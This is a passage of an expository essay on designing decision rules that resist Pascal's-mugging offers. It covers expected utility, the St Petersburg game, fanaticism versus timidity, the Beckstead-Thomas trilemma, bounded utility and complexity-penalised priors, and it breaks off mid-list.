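# Designing decision theories that resist offers of enormous speculative payoffs

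## The offer, and why expected-utility maximisation accepts it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its options will lead to. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. It then takes the option with the largest total. This is sensible for most everyday choices, but it seems to go wrong when an offer combines a tiny probability with an enormous payoff, because a large enough payoff can make up for any probability above zero. An agent that follows the rule may then hand its money to anyone who promises enough, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. People who want a rule that refuses such offers have tried changing the probabilities, the utilities, the treatment of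 small probabilities and the weighing of risk, but each of these changes has drawbacks.

### Two muggings

The name comes from Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he does not get them, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) 7.6 trillion layers tall. The number in the threat has four arrows and is far larger still.

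The number's short description matters more than its size. Yudkowsky considered an agent that sets its probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A story about powers from outside the Matrix needs a long program, so it starts out extremely improbable. But vastly increasing the number of victims in that story adds only a few bits, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives approximately 3↑↑↑↑3. He worried about an AI that reasoned this way and could not dismiss the stranger as a person would. He had no satisfactory solution, and said he would sooner doubt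 his own grasp of rationality than pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue and replaced the threat with a promise. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal several times the wallet's value tomorrow if Pascal hands it over tonight. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal replies that he doubts the mugger has 20,000 livres. This is a good answer because the probability of payment has dropped as the promise has grown, so the bigger offer need not be better than the smaller one.

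The mugger claims magic powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives this one chance in a quadrillion (10^15), and one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the man has the powers and will also honour any promise he makes, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10^16 happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 10^18, which is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet. He loses it because he assigns the same probability to every possible promise, so the mugger can raise the expected payoff simply by promising more. Pascal would also lose the wallet if the probability fell as the promise grew, as long as it fell more slowly than the promise grew. Yudkowsky's argument about program length supports this weaker assumption.

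The mugger can make the argument without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), the mugger argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and from tiny but realistic chances that an everyday action affects it.

The mugging differs from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should believe in God because the reward is infinite. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so the smallest chance of heaven outweighs every finite consideration. The wager is fairly easy to criticise, because there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists, and because options that all have infinite expectation can't be ranked. One can also refuse to allow infinite values in the calculation. Bostrom's Pascal tries this, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". The EA Forum's entry on the mugging accordingly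 treats it as separate from the known paradoxes of infinity.

With finite payoffs, the possible gains and losses from paying do not cancel either. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more, and another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would dictate. At these stakes, even a slight tendency to keep promises is enough to favour paying. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 10^-20 to the hypothesis that paying will bring a gain of 10^30 units, and a probability a tenth of one per cent lower to the hypothesis that paying will bring an equal loss. The probabilities differ by 10^-23, so together the two hypotheses add ten million units to the expected value of paying.

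### The arithmetic of the offer

A *prospect* is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The *payoff* in an outcome is the amount of some good (money, years of life, lives saved) that someone gains or loses, measured from a fixed baseline. *Utility* is the number a decision rule assigns to an outcome, and it need not rise in proportion to the payoff. The *expected utility* of a prospect is the sum, over all its outcomes, of probability times utility.

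Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954) gives the example of a very poor man who holds a lottery ticket that will yield either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, even though its expected payoff is 1/2 × 20,000 + 1/2 × 0 = 10,000 ducats. If, for illustration, the man's utility is the square root of his payoff, then 9,000 ducats have a utility of about 95, while the ticket has an expected utility of 1/2 × 141, or about 71, so selling is the better choice. A rich man, to whom the last of the 20,000 ducats is worth nearly as much as the first, would do well to buy the ticket for 9,000 ducats.

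Now take, as a running example, an offer to pay 1 unit for a probability of 10^-20 of receiving 10^30 units. Let utility equal payoff for the moment. Refusing has an expected utility of 0. Accepting has an expected utility of

10^-20 × 10^30 − 1 = 10^10 − 1,

so the maximiser pays. It would have paid anything up to ten billion units. It will also, almost certainly, get nothing: an agent that bought a billion such chances, each independent of the others, would have about one chance in a hundred billion of ever winning.

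If the agent grows more suspicious and halves its probability, the stranger can double the promise to 2 × 10^30, which brings the expected payoff back to 10^10. If the agent divides its probability by a million, the stranger can multiply the promise by a million. For a price c and a probability p, the offer is worth taking whenever the promise exceeds c/p. That threshold is finite for every p above zero, and the stranger can easily name a larger number. As long as utility equals payoff, the agent is safe only if its probability falls fast enough as the promise grows that the probability times the promise never exceeds the price.

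The problem also arises without a swindler. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, compares charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which is ten lives in expectation, and many people would happily choose it. Charity C has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000. The series continues, with smaller probabilities and larger payoffs, to Charity Z, which has a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people. C and Z also save ten lives in expectation, so a maximiser who counts every life equally must prefer Z to A and let one person die for a gamble that will almost certainly save no one.

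An agent that gives the stranger's story a probability of zero can never learn that it was wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the agent updates by multiplying the odds of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the odds start at 10^-20 and the stranger correctly calls 77 tosses of a fair coin in a row. If real powers would guarantee the calls, and the agent can rule out trickery, that ratio is 2^77 and the odds are now about 1,500 to 1 in his favour. Had the odds started at zero, they would still be zero, however many tosses he called. Bostrom's mugger makes the point more simply when he reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible". An agent might still keep the small probability among its beliefs but ignore it when making decisions, an approach that changes the decision rule and has a long history.

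### The St Petersburg game

In September 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent five problems to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who was writing a book on games of chance. The last of them has become the St Petersburg game. In the modern version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives it, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this happens on flip n the player receives 2^n units. The probability of that is 1/2^n. The expected payoff is therefore

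1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which passes every finite number. A player who maximises expected payoff should give any finite sum for one turn at the game, though half the time he will get 2 units and three times in four no more than 4.

The schedule of prizes already contains the mugger's trick, because each further flip halves the probability and doubles the payoff, adding one more unit to the expectation. Every payoff is finite but the expectation is infinite, which also causes problems for dominance principles. Hájek and Smithson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, call the paradox contagious because the expectation is infinite again if an agent gives any positive probability to the bank keeping its promise. It therefore does not help to object that no bank could cover the larger prizes.

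The *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013) shows that Nicolaus saw a difficulty in the problem, though Montmort did not. Nicolaus's original game used a die, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on according to how long the player waits for a six. He got an expectation of −1/4 by algebra and infinity by summing the series. In February 1714 he concluded that the just value of a prospect is not always its expectation, since cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". He still held this view in 1728, when he wrote that nobody of good sense would give 20 coins for the game, because such a person treats the small chance of a great sum as impossible. He admitted that he could not say exactly how small a chance has to be before it can be neglected.

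Nicolaus was writing to Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, who had a different explanation. Cramer said that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible men value it by the use they can make of it. He calculated the worth of the coin game in two ways, with prizes starting at 1 coin. If every sum above 2^24 coins (about 17 million) is worth no more than 2^24, the game is worth 13 coins. If the worth of money rises as its square root, the game is worth a little under 3. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, independently reached much the same idea, using a logarithm instead of the square root. He published it in 1738 in the journal of the Petersburg academy, from which the game takes its name. Nicolaus, who had seen a draft in 1732, called the theory "most ingenious" but told Daniel that it missed the point, because the question was what a player owes in fairness for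 a turn at the game, not how much pleasure the winnings would bring.

Ignoring small probabilities and letting utility rise more slowly than money are still two of the main repairs. Cramer's first calculation puts a ceiling on utility, while his second only slows its rise. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that slowing the rise is not enough, because larger prizes can make up the difference. The same is true of the mugging. With square-root utility, a probability of 10^-20 of receiving 10^30 units has an expected utility of 10^-20 × 10^15 = 10^-5. Keeping the 1 unit has a utility of 1, so the agent refuses. If the stranger then promises 10^42 units, the expected utility rises to 10^-20 × 10^21 = 10, and the agent pays.

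### Fanaticism and unbounded utility

Philosophers have a name for the disposition that the mugger exploits. *Fanaticism* is the view that

for any finite payoff x, and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p (and otherwise nothing) is better than getting x for sure.

Beckstead and Thomas (*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, 2023) call fanaticism "recklessness". The order of the clauses in the definition matters because y may depend on both x and p. A fanatical agent can reject the offer in the running example, as the square-root agent did, provided that it would accept some larger payoff at the same odds.

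For an agent that maximises expected utility, fanaticism is true exactly when utility has no upper bound. Beckstead and Thomas prove this for expected value in a footnote, and the proof carries over to any utility function that rises with the payoff. Here u denotes utility, and getting nothing has utility 0.

If u has no upper bound, then for any payoff x and any probability p above zero, some finite payoff y has utility greater than u(x)/p. So p × u(y) is greater than u(x). This means that getting y with probability p has a higher expected utility than getting x for sure, so an expected-utility maximiser prefers the long shot.

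Now suppose that u never rises above some ceiling M. Take a payoff x with positive utility and a probability p smaller than u(x)/M. Then for every payoff y, p × u(y) is at most p × M, which is less than u(x). No payoff offered at that probability is better than getting x for certain, so fanaticism is false.

Multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results leads to the mugging only if the utility function has no ceiling, and whether to use such a function is a separate decision. A ceiling is easy to believe in for money, as Cramer saw, but much harder for lives, since it is not obvious why the billionth life saved should count for less than the first. Beckstead and Thomas note that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism are fanatical about the creation of good lives.

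The same argument applies to losses, with a lower bound on utility in place of an upper bound. This version matters for Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens deaths and offers nothing. An agent whose utility has an upper bound but no lower bound would refuse Bostrom's mugger but still give Yudkowsky's mugger five dollars. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that value has a lower bound, because further years of bad life do not seem to become any less bad as they add up.

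## Setting the requirements, and which of them conflict

An agent that never paid for anything uncertain would refuse the stranger's offer, but it would also never buy a smoke alarm. The designer of a decision rule must therefore specify what the rule should do besides refuse such offers. A reasonable specification has seven requirements.

1. The rule refuses to pay 1 unit for a probability of 10^-20 of receiving 10^30 units.
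2. It still refuses when the stranger raises the promise, to any finite size.
3. It accepts ordinary long shots that are worth taking, such as the smoke alarm.
4. Its ranking is transitive: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
5. It respects dominance: if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, it does not prefer B.
6. Facts that the choice cannot affect, such as how many happy people live in a distant galaxy, do not decide the choice.
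7. No series of offers, each of which the agent accepts, leaves it worse off for certain.

The second requirement can be read in two ways. It is easy to meet if it concerns offers that become less likely to pay out as the promised payoff grows, and the probability falls fast enough that even an agent maximising expected payoff would keep refusing. It is harder to meet if the probability stays at 10^-20 however large the promised payoff, as it would for a ticket in an honest lottery with printed odds. A rule that meets this harder version cannot be fanatical.

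### Mugger and Moonshot

The third requirement rules out the crudest fix, which is to refuse every long shot. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, the philosopher Kaczmarek describes two offers, each of which would cost him his pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will prevent the deaths of a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord withholding medicine that would save millions of children promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man's offer but accept the warlord's, and he thinks any minimally considerate person would accept hers too. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, so a rule based only on expected value must treat them alike. A few of the people he spoke to thought it permissible to refuse both, but even they found it especially strange that rationality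 would require paying the mugger.

A probability threshold could separate the two offers as they stand, but it may fail if the warlord changes her condition. If the medicine would save two million children, equal expected values mean that the spell is 500 million times less probable than the snow, so a rule could ignore the spell and still count the snow. But suppose the warlord instead asks for a hundred heads in a row from a fair coin. There is nothing fantastic about that, yet its probability is about 10^-30, which may well be lower than the probability an agent gives to the spell. Kaczmarek concludes that the mugger's story has some fault besides improbability, and he would let an agent ignore only outlandish possibilities, those that would overturn its understanding of how the world works. The hundred heads are also a problem for his proposal, because it is much less clear that a considerate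 person must make a real sacrifice for a chance of 10^-30, however many children need the medicine, and disbelief in magic can't explain that reluctance.

Resisting swindlers and rejecting fanaticism are therefore different aims, and a rule can achieve either without the other. If a fanatical agent's probability for a promise falls faster than the promise grows, no mugger can persuade it by promising more. But it would still give up a sure benefit of any size for a ticket in an honest lottery with tiny odds and a large enough prize. An agent that ignores every probability below 10^-15 is not fanatical, but a swindler can still rob it if it gives his story one chance in a million. Kaczmarek admits that his proposal has a similar weakness, since the warlord may intend to dump the medicine in the ocean whether or not it snows.

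A designer concerned only with swindlers can adjust the agent's probabilities and leave the rest of the decision rule alone, but a theorem constrains any rule that must also refuse the honest lottery.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas introduce the theorem with a story. A dying patient has a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. The patient accepts, and the devil offers another, good for 100 years with probability 0.999^2. Every trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Within an hour, the patient has made 50,000 trades.

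| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | about 0.01 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^-21 |

The patient dies that night, after a series of trades that together exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death. It is hard to say which trade was the mistake. Each one multiplied the expected number of years by 9.99, and turning down ten times as much life to avoid an extra 0.1 per cent risk seems timid.

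The general result does not depend on these numbers, or on years of life, or on the agent's maximising expected utility. It uses the idea of a *standard of closeness*, which settles when two probabilities are close enough for the drop from the higher to the lower to count as slight. "Differing by no more than 0.1 per cent" is one such standard. Beckstead and Thomas assume only that if p is close to q then q is close to p, and that the numbers close to any p include everything in some interval around it. *Timidity* is then the following claim:

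for every standard of closeness, there are a finite payoff x and two close probabilities p > q, both above zero, such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting y with probability q, for every finite payoff y.

The theorem is that every ranking of prospects is timid, fanatical or non-transitive. To prove it, suppose that a ranking is transitive and not timid. Since it is not timid, a large enough payoff always makes up for a drop in probability that is slight by some fixed standard. Take any payoff x and any target probability above zero. Start with x for certain and lower the probability to the target in a finite number of slight steps, each time choosing a payoff large enough to make the new prospect better than the previous one. By transitivity, the last prospect, a finite payoff at the target probability, is better than x for certain. Since x and the target were arbitrary,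 the ranking is fanatical.

The assumption about intervals ensures that a series of slight drops can reach the target. Without it, the drops might get smaller and smaller, so that the probability approaches some level above the target and never passes it, as in Zeno's paradox. With the assumption, that level has an interval of close numbers around it. Once the probability is inside the interval, one slight drop takes it to the level and another takes it below. With the 0.1 per cent standard, 46,029 drops are enough to get from certainty to 10^-20, the probability in the running example.

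The proof also works for losses, with "better" and "worse" exchanged. A transitive rule must then either sometimes pass up a deal that brings far less suffering at a slightly higher probability, or prefer many years of certain suffering to a tiny chance of sufficiently many more. Yudkowsky's mugger exploits the second disposition.

Someone who gives up the fourth requirement can accept every trade and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Francis, in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the theorem, asks how the last deal could fail to beat the first if the deals keep getting better. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this option, but they think a reader could fairly take it more seriously after seeing the problems with the other two. It also creates a practical problem for a designer. If the rule ranks the first ticket above the last and each later ticket above the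 one before, then every ticket has another ranked above it, so a patient who could choose freely among all 50,001 would have no best choice. A trader could also charge the patient a fee for each step around the circle.

### What a fanatical rule has to accept

A designer might instead drop the first two requirements and let the rule be fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas show that such a rule has trouble with dominance. Their argument starts with any payoff x0. A fanatical rule ranks a 1/2 chance of some payoff x1 above getting x0 for certain, a 1/4 chance of some x2 above getting x1 for certain, a 1/8 chance of some x3 above getting x2 for certain, and so on. If the rule takes payoffs at face value and x0 is 1 unit, the next four payoffs could be 3, 13, 105 and 1,681. These chances can be combined into a single gamble that pays x1 with probability 1/2, x2 with probability 1/4, x3 with probability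 1/8, and so on without end.

Whatever happens, this gamble pays at least as much as a 1/8 chance of x3 and nothing otherwise. By the fifth requirement, it is at least as good as that chance, which is better than x2 for certain. So the gamble is better than x2. The same reasoning applies at every place in the sequence, so the gamble is better than every payoff it can yield.

This breaks a companion principle, that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. If A and B are two separate gambles of this kind, then however B turns out, the agent would gladly trade its winnings for A, which is still unplayed. Yet A is not better than B beforehand, because they offer the same payoffs at the same probabilities. Anyone who maximises expected payoff already violates the principle in the ordinary St Petersburg game. Beckstead and Thomas's construction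 extends the problem to every fanatical rule, including rules that never calculate an expectation. A transitive fanatical rule must give up either the companion principle or the fifth requirement, and Beckstead and Thomas find the fifth requirement even harder to deny.

Infinite payoffs create a second problem, because a fanatical agent ends up accepting something like Pascal's wager. Suppose it can have x for certain or an infinite payoff with probability p. Fanaticism implies that some finite payoff y at probability p is better than x for certain. An infinite payoff is better than y, so by dominance the infinite payoff at probability p is at least as good as y at probability p, and by transitivity it is better than x for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. The agent would refuse to give up x for a given finite prize if the probability of winning were low enough,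 but it would give up x for an infinite prize at any probability above zero.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the conclusion of this argument. In a case he calls Dyson's Wager, a donor can either spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Fanaticism favours the research even if the chance is one in 10^100, and Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

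It is uncertain how much an obsession with infinite payoffs would change behaviour in practice. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that whatever best helps our descendants survive and flourish may also give them the best chance of finding an infinite payoff, if one exists. The agent's reasons would still be peculiar. Its main reason to avoid smoking might be that a longer life gives it more time to discover how to provide infinite value, with lung cancer a relatively minor consideration. The two goals could also conflict. A civilisation that was almost sure infinite payoffs were impossible would have to choose between building an extremely good finite utopia and searching for an infinite payoff. An infinity-obsessed civilisation would probably devote nearly all its resources to the search, and continue even as success seemed less likely, because it could never be completely certain that infinite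 payoffs were impossible.

A designer can't avoid the problem just by forbidding infinite values. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fanatical rule will probably also rank any chance of playing the endless gamble above any certain finite payoff, even though every prize in that gamble is finite. Their argument also assumes that A is better than B if A is at least as good supposing some event happens and better supposing it does not. They note that the leading timid rules avoid both the dominance problem and the obsession with infinity.

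### Whether to trust the intuition against fanaticism

Most people who reject fanaticism do so first because it seems absurd, and its defenders reply that people judge small probabilities badly. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In a third, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, Wilkinson argues, their intuitions against fanatical choices deserve little weight. Beckstead and Thomas add that nobody can properly imagine arbitrarily large payoffs. They also suspect that people carry over worries from real life, where someone offered enormous stakes at tiny odds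 has reason to suspect trickery or hallucination. If a hypothetical case rules these out, taking the long shot might be reasonable.

These experiments show that people make a mistake at 1%, which experience can correct. Someone who ignores a 1% risk every week will probably suffer for it within two years. Nobody can check a judgement about 10^-20 this way, so the experiments are a reason to be less confident in the intuition against fanaticism, but they don't support the opposite view. The point about large numbers applies to both sides. The devil's trades seem like improvements, but nobody has much grasp of the difference between 10^40,000 and 10^40,001 years.

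Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* offers a better argument for fanaticism, one that starts from small numbers. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can head for just one. The small island has one inhabitant, whom the captain is certain to reach. The large island has four, whom the captain can reach only if the sea is calm enough, which has probability 1/3. Suppose the captain does not know who is where, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Each person then has a 3/15 chance of survival if the boat heads for the small island and a 4/15 chance if it heads for the large one. Heading for the large island is better for everyone, so it is plausibly better overall. If it makes no moral difference which people are saved, it is still better when the captain knows who is where.

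The same reasoning applies whenever heading for the large island would save more people in expectation. For example, there might be one person on the small island and 10^21 on the large one, with a 10^-20 probability of reaching the large one. When nobody knows who is where, each person has about one chance in 10^21 of being saved if the boat goes to the small island, and about ten times that if it goes to the large one. Heading for the large island is therefore better for everyone, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. The argument does not rely on feelings about huge numbers or assume that people should be neutral about risk. Kowalczyk accepts that it will not persuade someone who ignores small probabilities when judging what is best overall, but he finds that position implausible because it ignores a possibility that no individual on the islands could reasonably ignore.

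Kowalczyk also explains the intuition more charitably than Wilkinson does. Suppose a reliable expert reports that a small donation has 1 chance in 80 quadrillion of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The donation would save 1.25 lives in expectation, which is better than saving one life for certain. But every estimate has a margin of error, and even if the expert's is only 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expectation could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives. A sensible person would then doubt whether the donation was better, even if fanaticism were true. This explains the unease, but it doesn't give a designer a way to make a system refuse such offers. An expected-utility maximiser that gave equal weight to errors in either direction would still expect 1.25 lives. Multiplying the promised lives by ten would also raise the low end of the range to 2.5 lives, which is more than the one life saved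 for certain.

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, agrees that first reactions to tiny probabilities deserve suspicion, but says his opposition to fanaticism only gets stronger on reflection. He points to the gamble that is better than all its own outcomes, and to the practical consequences of infinity obsession. An agent can't be certain that its actions have no bearing on infinite value, and it would be "suspiciously convenient" if all the tiny effects cancelled exactly. So a fanatical agent would have to spend its life looking for minute differences in the probability of infinite value. Barrett's reply succeeds against Wilkinson's use of psychology, because the dominance problem is proved and would remain even if everybody judged probabilities perfectly. But it does not by itself show that fanaticism is false, since Kowalczyk's argument does not rest on a gut reaction either,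 and a rule that rejects fanaticism has its own drawbacks.

### Deciding where the rule is timid

By the trilemma, a transitive rule that refuses the honest lottery must be timid somewhere, meaning that at some point it must turn down a slight drop in probability no matter how large a payoff comes with it. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, but he grants that some people may find timidity easier to accept, and that its only obvious fault is that it clashes with intuition. He rests his case mainly on other arguments.

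Beckstead and Thomas think the clash is worse than it first appears. Suppose a mechanism has a 0.1 probability of being triggered, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. A timid rule might treat this as no worse than saving any number of lives with probability 0.099. Suppose the mechanism is then changed so that, when triggered, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. That is surely better. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives 99% of the time it is triggered and nobody otherwise, which amounts to saving 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099. If the timid rule is transitive, it has to treat at least one of these changes as not an improvement, even though each one saves ten times as many lives in 99% of the cases where the mechanism is triggered and only one fewer in the rest.

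Barrett answers that a vague boundary would produce this impression. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, no slight drop ever seems to take a probability from worth considering to negligible, even though 0.9 is clearly worth considering and 10^-27 (to him) clearly is not. This may well explain why each of the devil's trades looks attractive, but it is less useful for writing down a rule. If the devil makes his 50,000 offers in order, the agent must accept or decline each one, so unless it accepts them all, there must be a first offer that it declines.

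Transitivity also limits how widely a rule can refuse. In the honest lottery, the prize is impossible unless the agent pays. More often, an agent can only slightly change the probability of something that might happen anyway, as a voter does when the preferred candidate already has a fair chance. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) considers a rule that refuses in these cases too, always preferring some fixed, certain improvement to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the stakes. He shows that the rule's preferences form a cycle if every outcome has a better one and the rule prefers a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain.

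For example, suppose a rule always prefers a sure gain of 1 unit to a one-in-a-thousand change in the probability of any outcome. The agent starts with 1,001 units for certain, and there are a thousand equally likely cases. The first trade adds 1 unit in every case except the first, where the agent's holding falls from 1,001 to 1. The second adds 1 unit in every case except the second, where the holding falls from 1,002 to 2. The rule approves each trade, because each brings a gain of 1 unit in exchange for a one-in-a-thousand shift from a large amount to a small one. After a thousand trades, the agent holds exactly 1,000 units in every case, one fewer than it started with. A rule that disregarded only shifts below 10^-15 would need at least 10^15 trades to complete such a cycle, which makes it harder to exploit but no more consistent.

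Tarsney suggests requiring neither refusal nor acceptance. The agent's preferences would be incomplete, so in some cases it would neither prefer the long shot or the sure payoff nor regard them as equally good, and either choice would be rational. This is a reasonable view of what rationality demands of a person, but it does not meet the first requirement, because the agent would still be allowed to accept. A designer would have to add something to settle the choice.

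A designer who is torn between a timid rule and a fanatical one also cannot solve the problem by giving some weight to each. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and never goes against a ranking on which all the candidate functions agree. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the candidates, each with a positive weight. If one candidate has no upper bound, neither does the sum. Suppose the agent gives a weight of one in a million to payoffs at face value, and the rest to a function that stays between 0 and 1. In the running example, the agent still accepts the offer, because the gain is about 10,000 and the loss is at most about 1.

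The remaining choice is where to put the timidity, which greatly affects the patient's chance of living in the case of the devil's tickets. One rule might bound the utility of extra life, giving x years a utility of x/(x + 10^10), which never reaches 1. This rule accepts 13 trades and refuses the fourteenth, leaving the patient with a ticket for 10^13 years that works with probability 0.987. Another rule might count every year equally but ignore probabilities below 10^-16. It meets the first two requirements, but it accepts 36,822 trades before it stops, by which time the patient is almost certain to die. Its threshold would have to be about one half to leave the patient an even chance of living, and it would then ignore risks such as house fires. The bounded rule treats the patient far better, but Francis also describes tickets that save lives instead of adding years. Applied to those, the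 bounded rule would refuse to save 10^14 people instead of 10^13 because of a tenth of a per cent of extra risk.

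## Lowering the probability of large promises

An agent can resist swindlers by believing a stranger less the more he promises. It still maximises expected utility, and its utility can still rise in proportion to the payoff. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an online essay, defends this approach as the most promising way to justify refusing to hand over one's wallet, because Beckstead and Thomas's theorem raises problems for the alternatives. It concedes that an agent with such beliefs may still take some long shots, and that new evidence could overcome the agent's initial doubts.

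### How fast the probability must fall

Suppose a stranger asks for c units and promises N units in return, and the agent gives probability p(N) to his keeping the promise. If utility equals payoff, the agent turns down every such offer as long as

p(N) × N < c, for every N.

The probability must therefore fall at least as fast as the promise grows. In the running example, it would have to be below 10^-30, so 10^-20 is ten billion times too high. A probability can approach zero and still fall too slowly. If it fell as 1/√N, the expected payoff would be √N, so a promise of 10^30 units would have an expected payoff of 10^15 units.

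Larger promises are harder to keep, which is one reason to assign them a lower probability. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replied to Bostrom that Pascal's confidence in the mugger should drop as the promised sum rises. He noted that Pascal already reasons this way in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, where he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres and the mugger does not object.

The argument works well for money, since every mugger has a limited amount, but it is weaker for magic. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, another online post, objects that Pascal's belief should depend on how the mugger would produce the reward. If the mugger has magic that can produce any amount, a larger promise is no harder for him to keep. Baumann could answer that the magic may have limits, which a larger promise is more likely to exceed. But as the promise grows, Pascal's probability falls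 towards the probability that the mugger is honest and his magic has no limits, but not below it. If that probability is above zero, Pascal will still accept a large enough promise.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, let Pascal try a formula with no such floor. In their continuation of the dialogue, he sets the probability of actually receiving x promised days of bliss at

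1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

However many days the mugger promises, the offer is now worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger asks Pascal to value the deal before hearing the promise, so Pascal assigns probability 1/2^x to a promise of x days. The deal's expected value is then a few billionths of a day. Next, the mugger introduces his Boss, who says that for every promise of x days, she will have 2^x colleagues silently promise the same. Their number cancels the factor of 1/2^x, so each large value of x adds almost a millionth of a day. Because there are infinitely many such values, the expected value becomes infinite. Pascal thinks the story is absurd and divides the expected value by 10^18, but it remains infinite.

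Pascal can make the total finite again by putting 2^x into the denominator of his formula. The mugger complains that Pascal chose this formula only to save his wallet, and hints that the Boss has further powers. Pascal admits he has no independent reason for the new formula. He could refuse to state any probabilities, but then he would have to explain why he states them for anything else. A designer can avoid changing the formula mid-conversation by fixing it in advance, but still needs a reason to choose it other than that it gives the desired answer.

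### Short descriptions of enormous numbers

Solomonoff induction, which halves the probability for every extra bit of description, does have an independent justification, because it is a general rule for learning from evidence. It also handles fairly large promises. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, considers a mugger who offers to save 10^100 lives. A hypothesis longer than 332 bits has a prior probability below about 10^-100, and a full description of the mugger's powers, his universe and his motives could easily be that long. The offer would then be worth less than one life. For the 10^30 units of the running example, 100 bits would be enough.

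But if the mugger promises 10^(10^100) lives instead, the hypothesis would need more than 10^100 bits to keep the expected gain below one life. That is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet 10^(10^100), like 3↑↑↑↑3, has a short description. Yudkowsky points out that Bostrom's 10^18 happy days are too few to cause this problem. The complexity penalty can offset the promised payoff unless the mugger names a number built by repeated exponentiation.

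The difficulty doesn't depend on anyone making an offer. An agent that considers every computable hypothesis will consider some in which its slightest movement affects 3↑↑↑3 people. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that such hypotheses can leave the agent without any expected utilities to compare. He treats the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input, and its utility depends on the output. The theorem makes three assumptions:

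- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the finitely many inputs it has already tried.
- These probabilities stay above some positive floor that a program could calculate from the function's place in a list of all programs.
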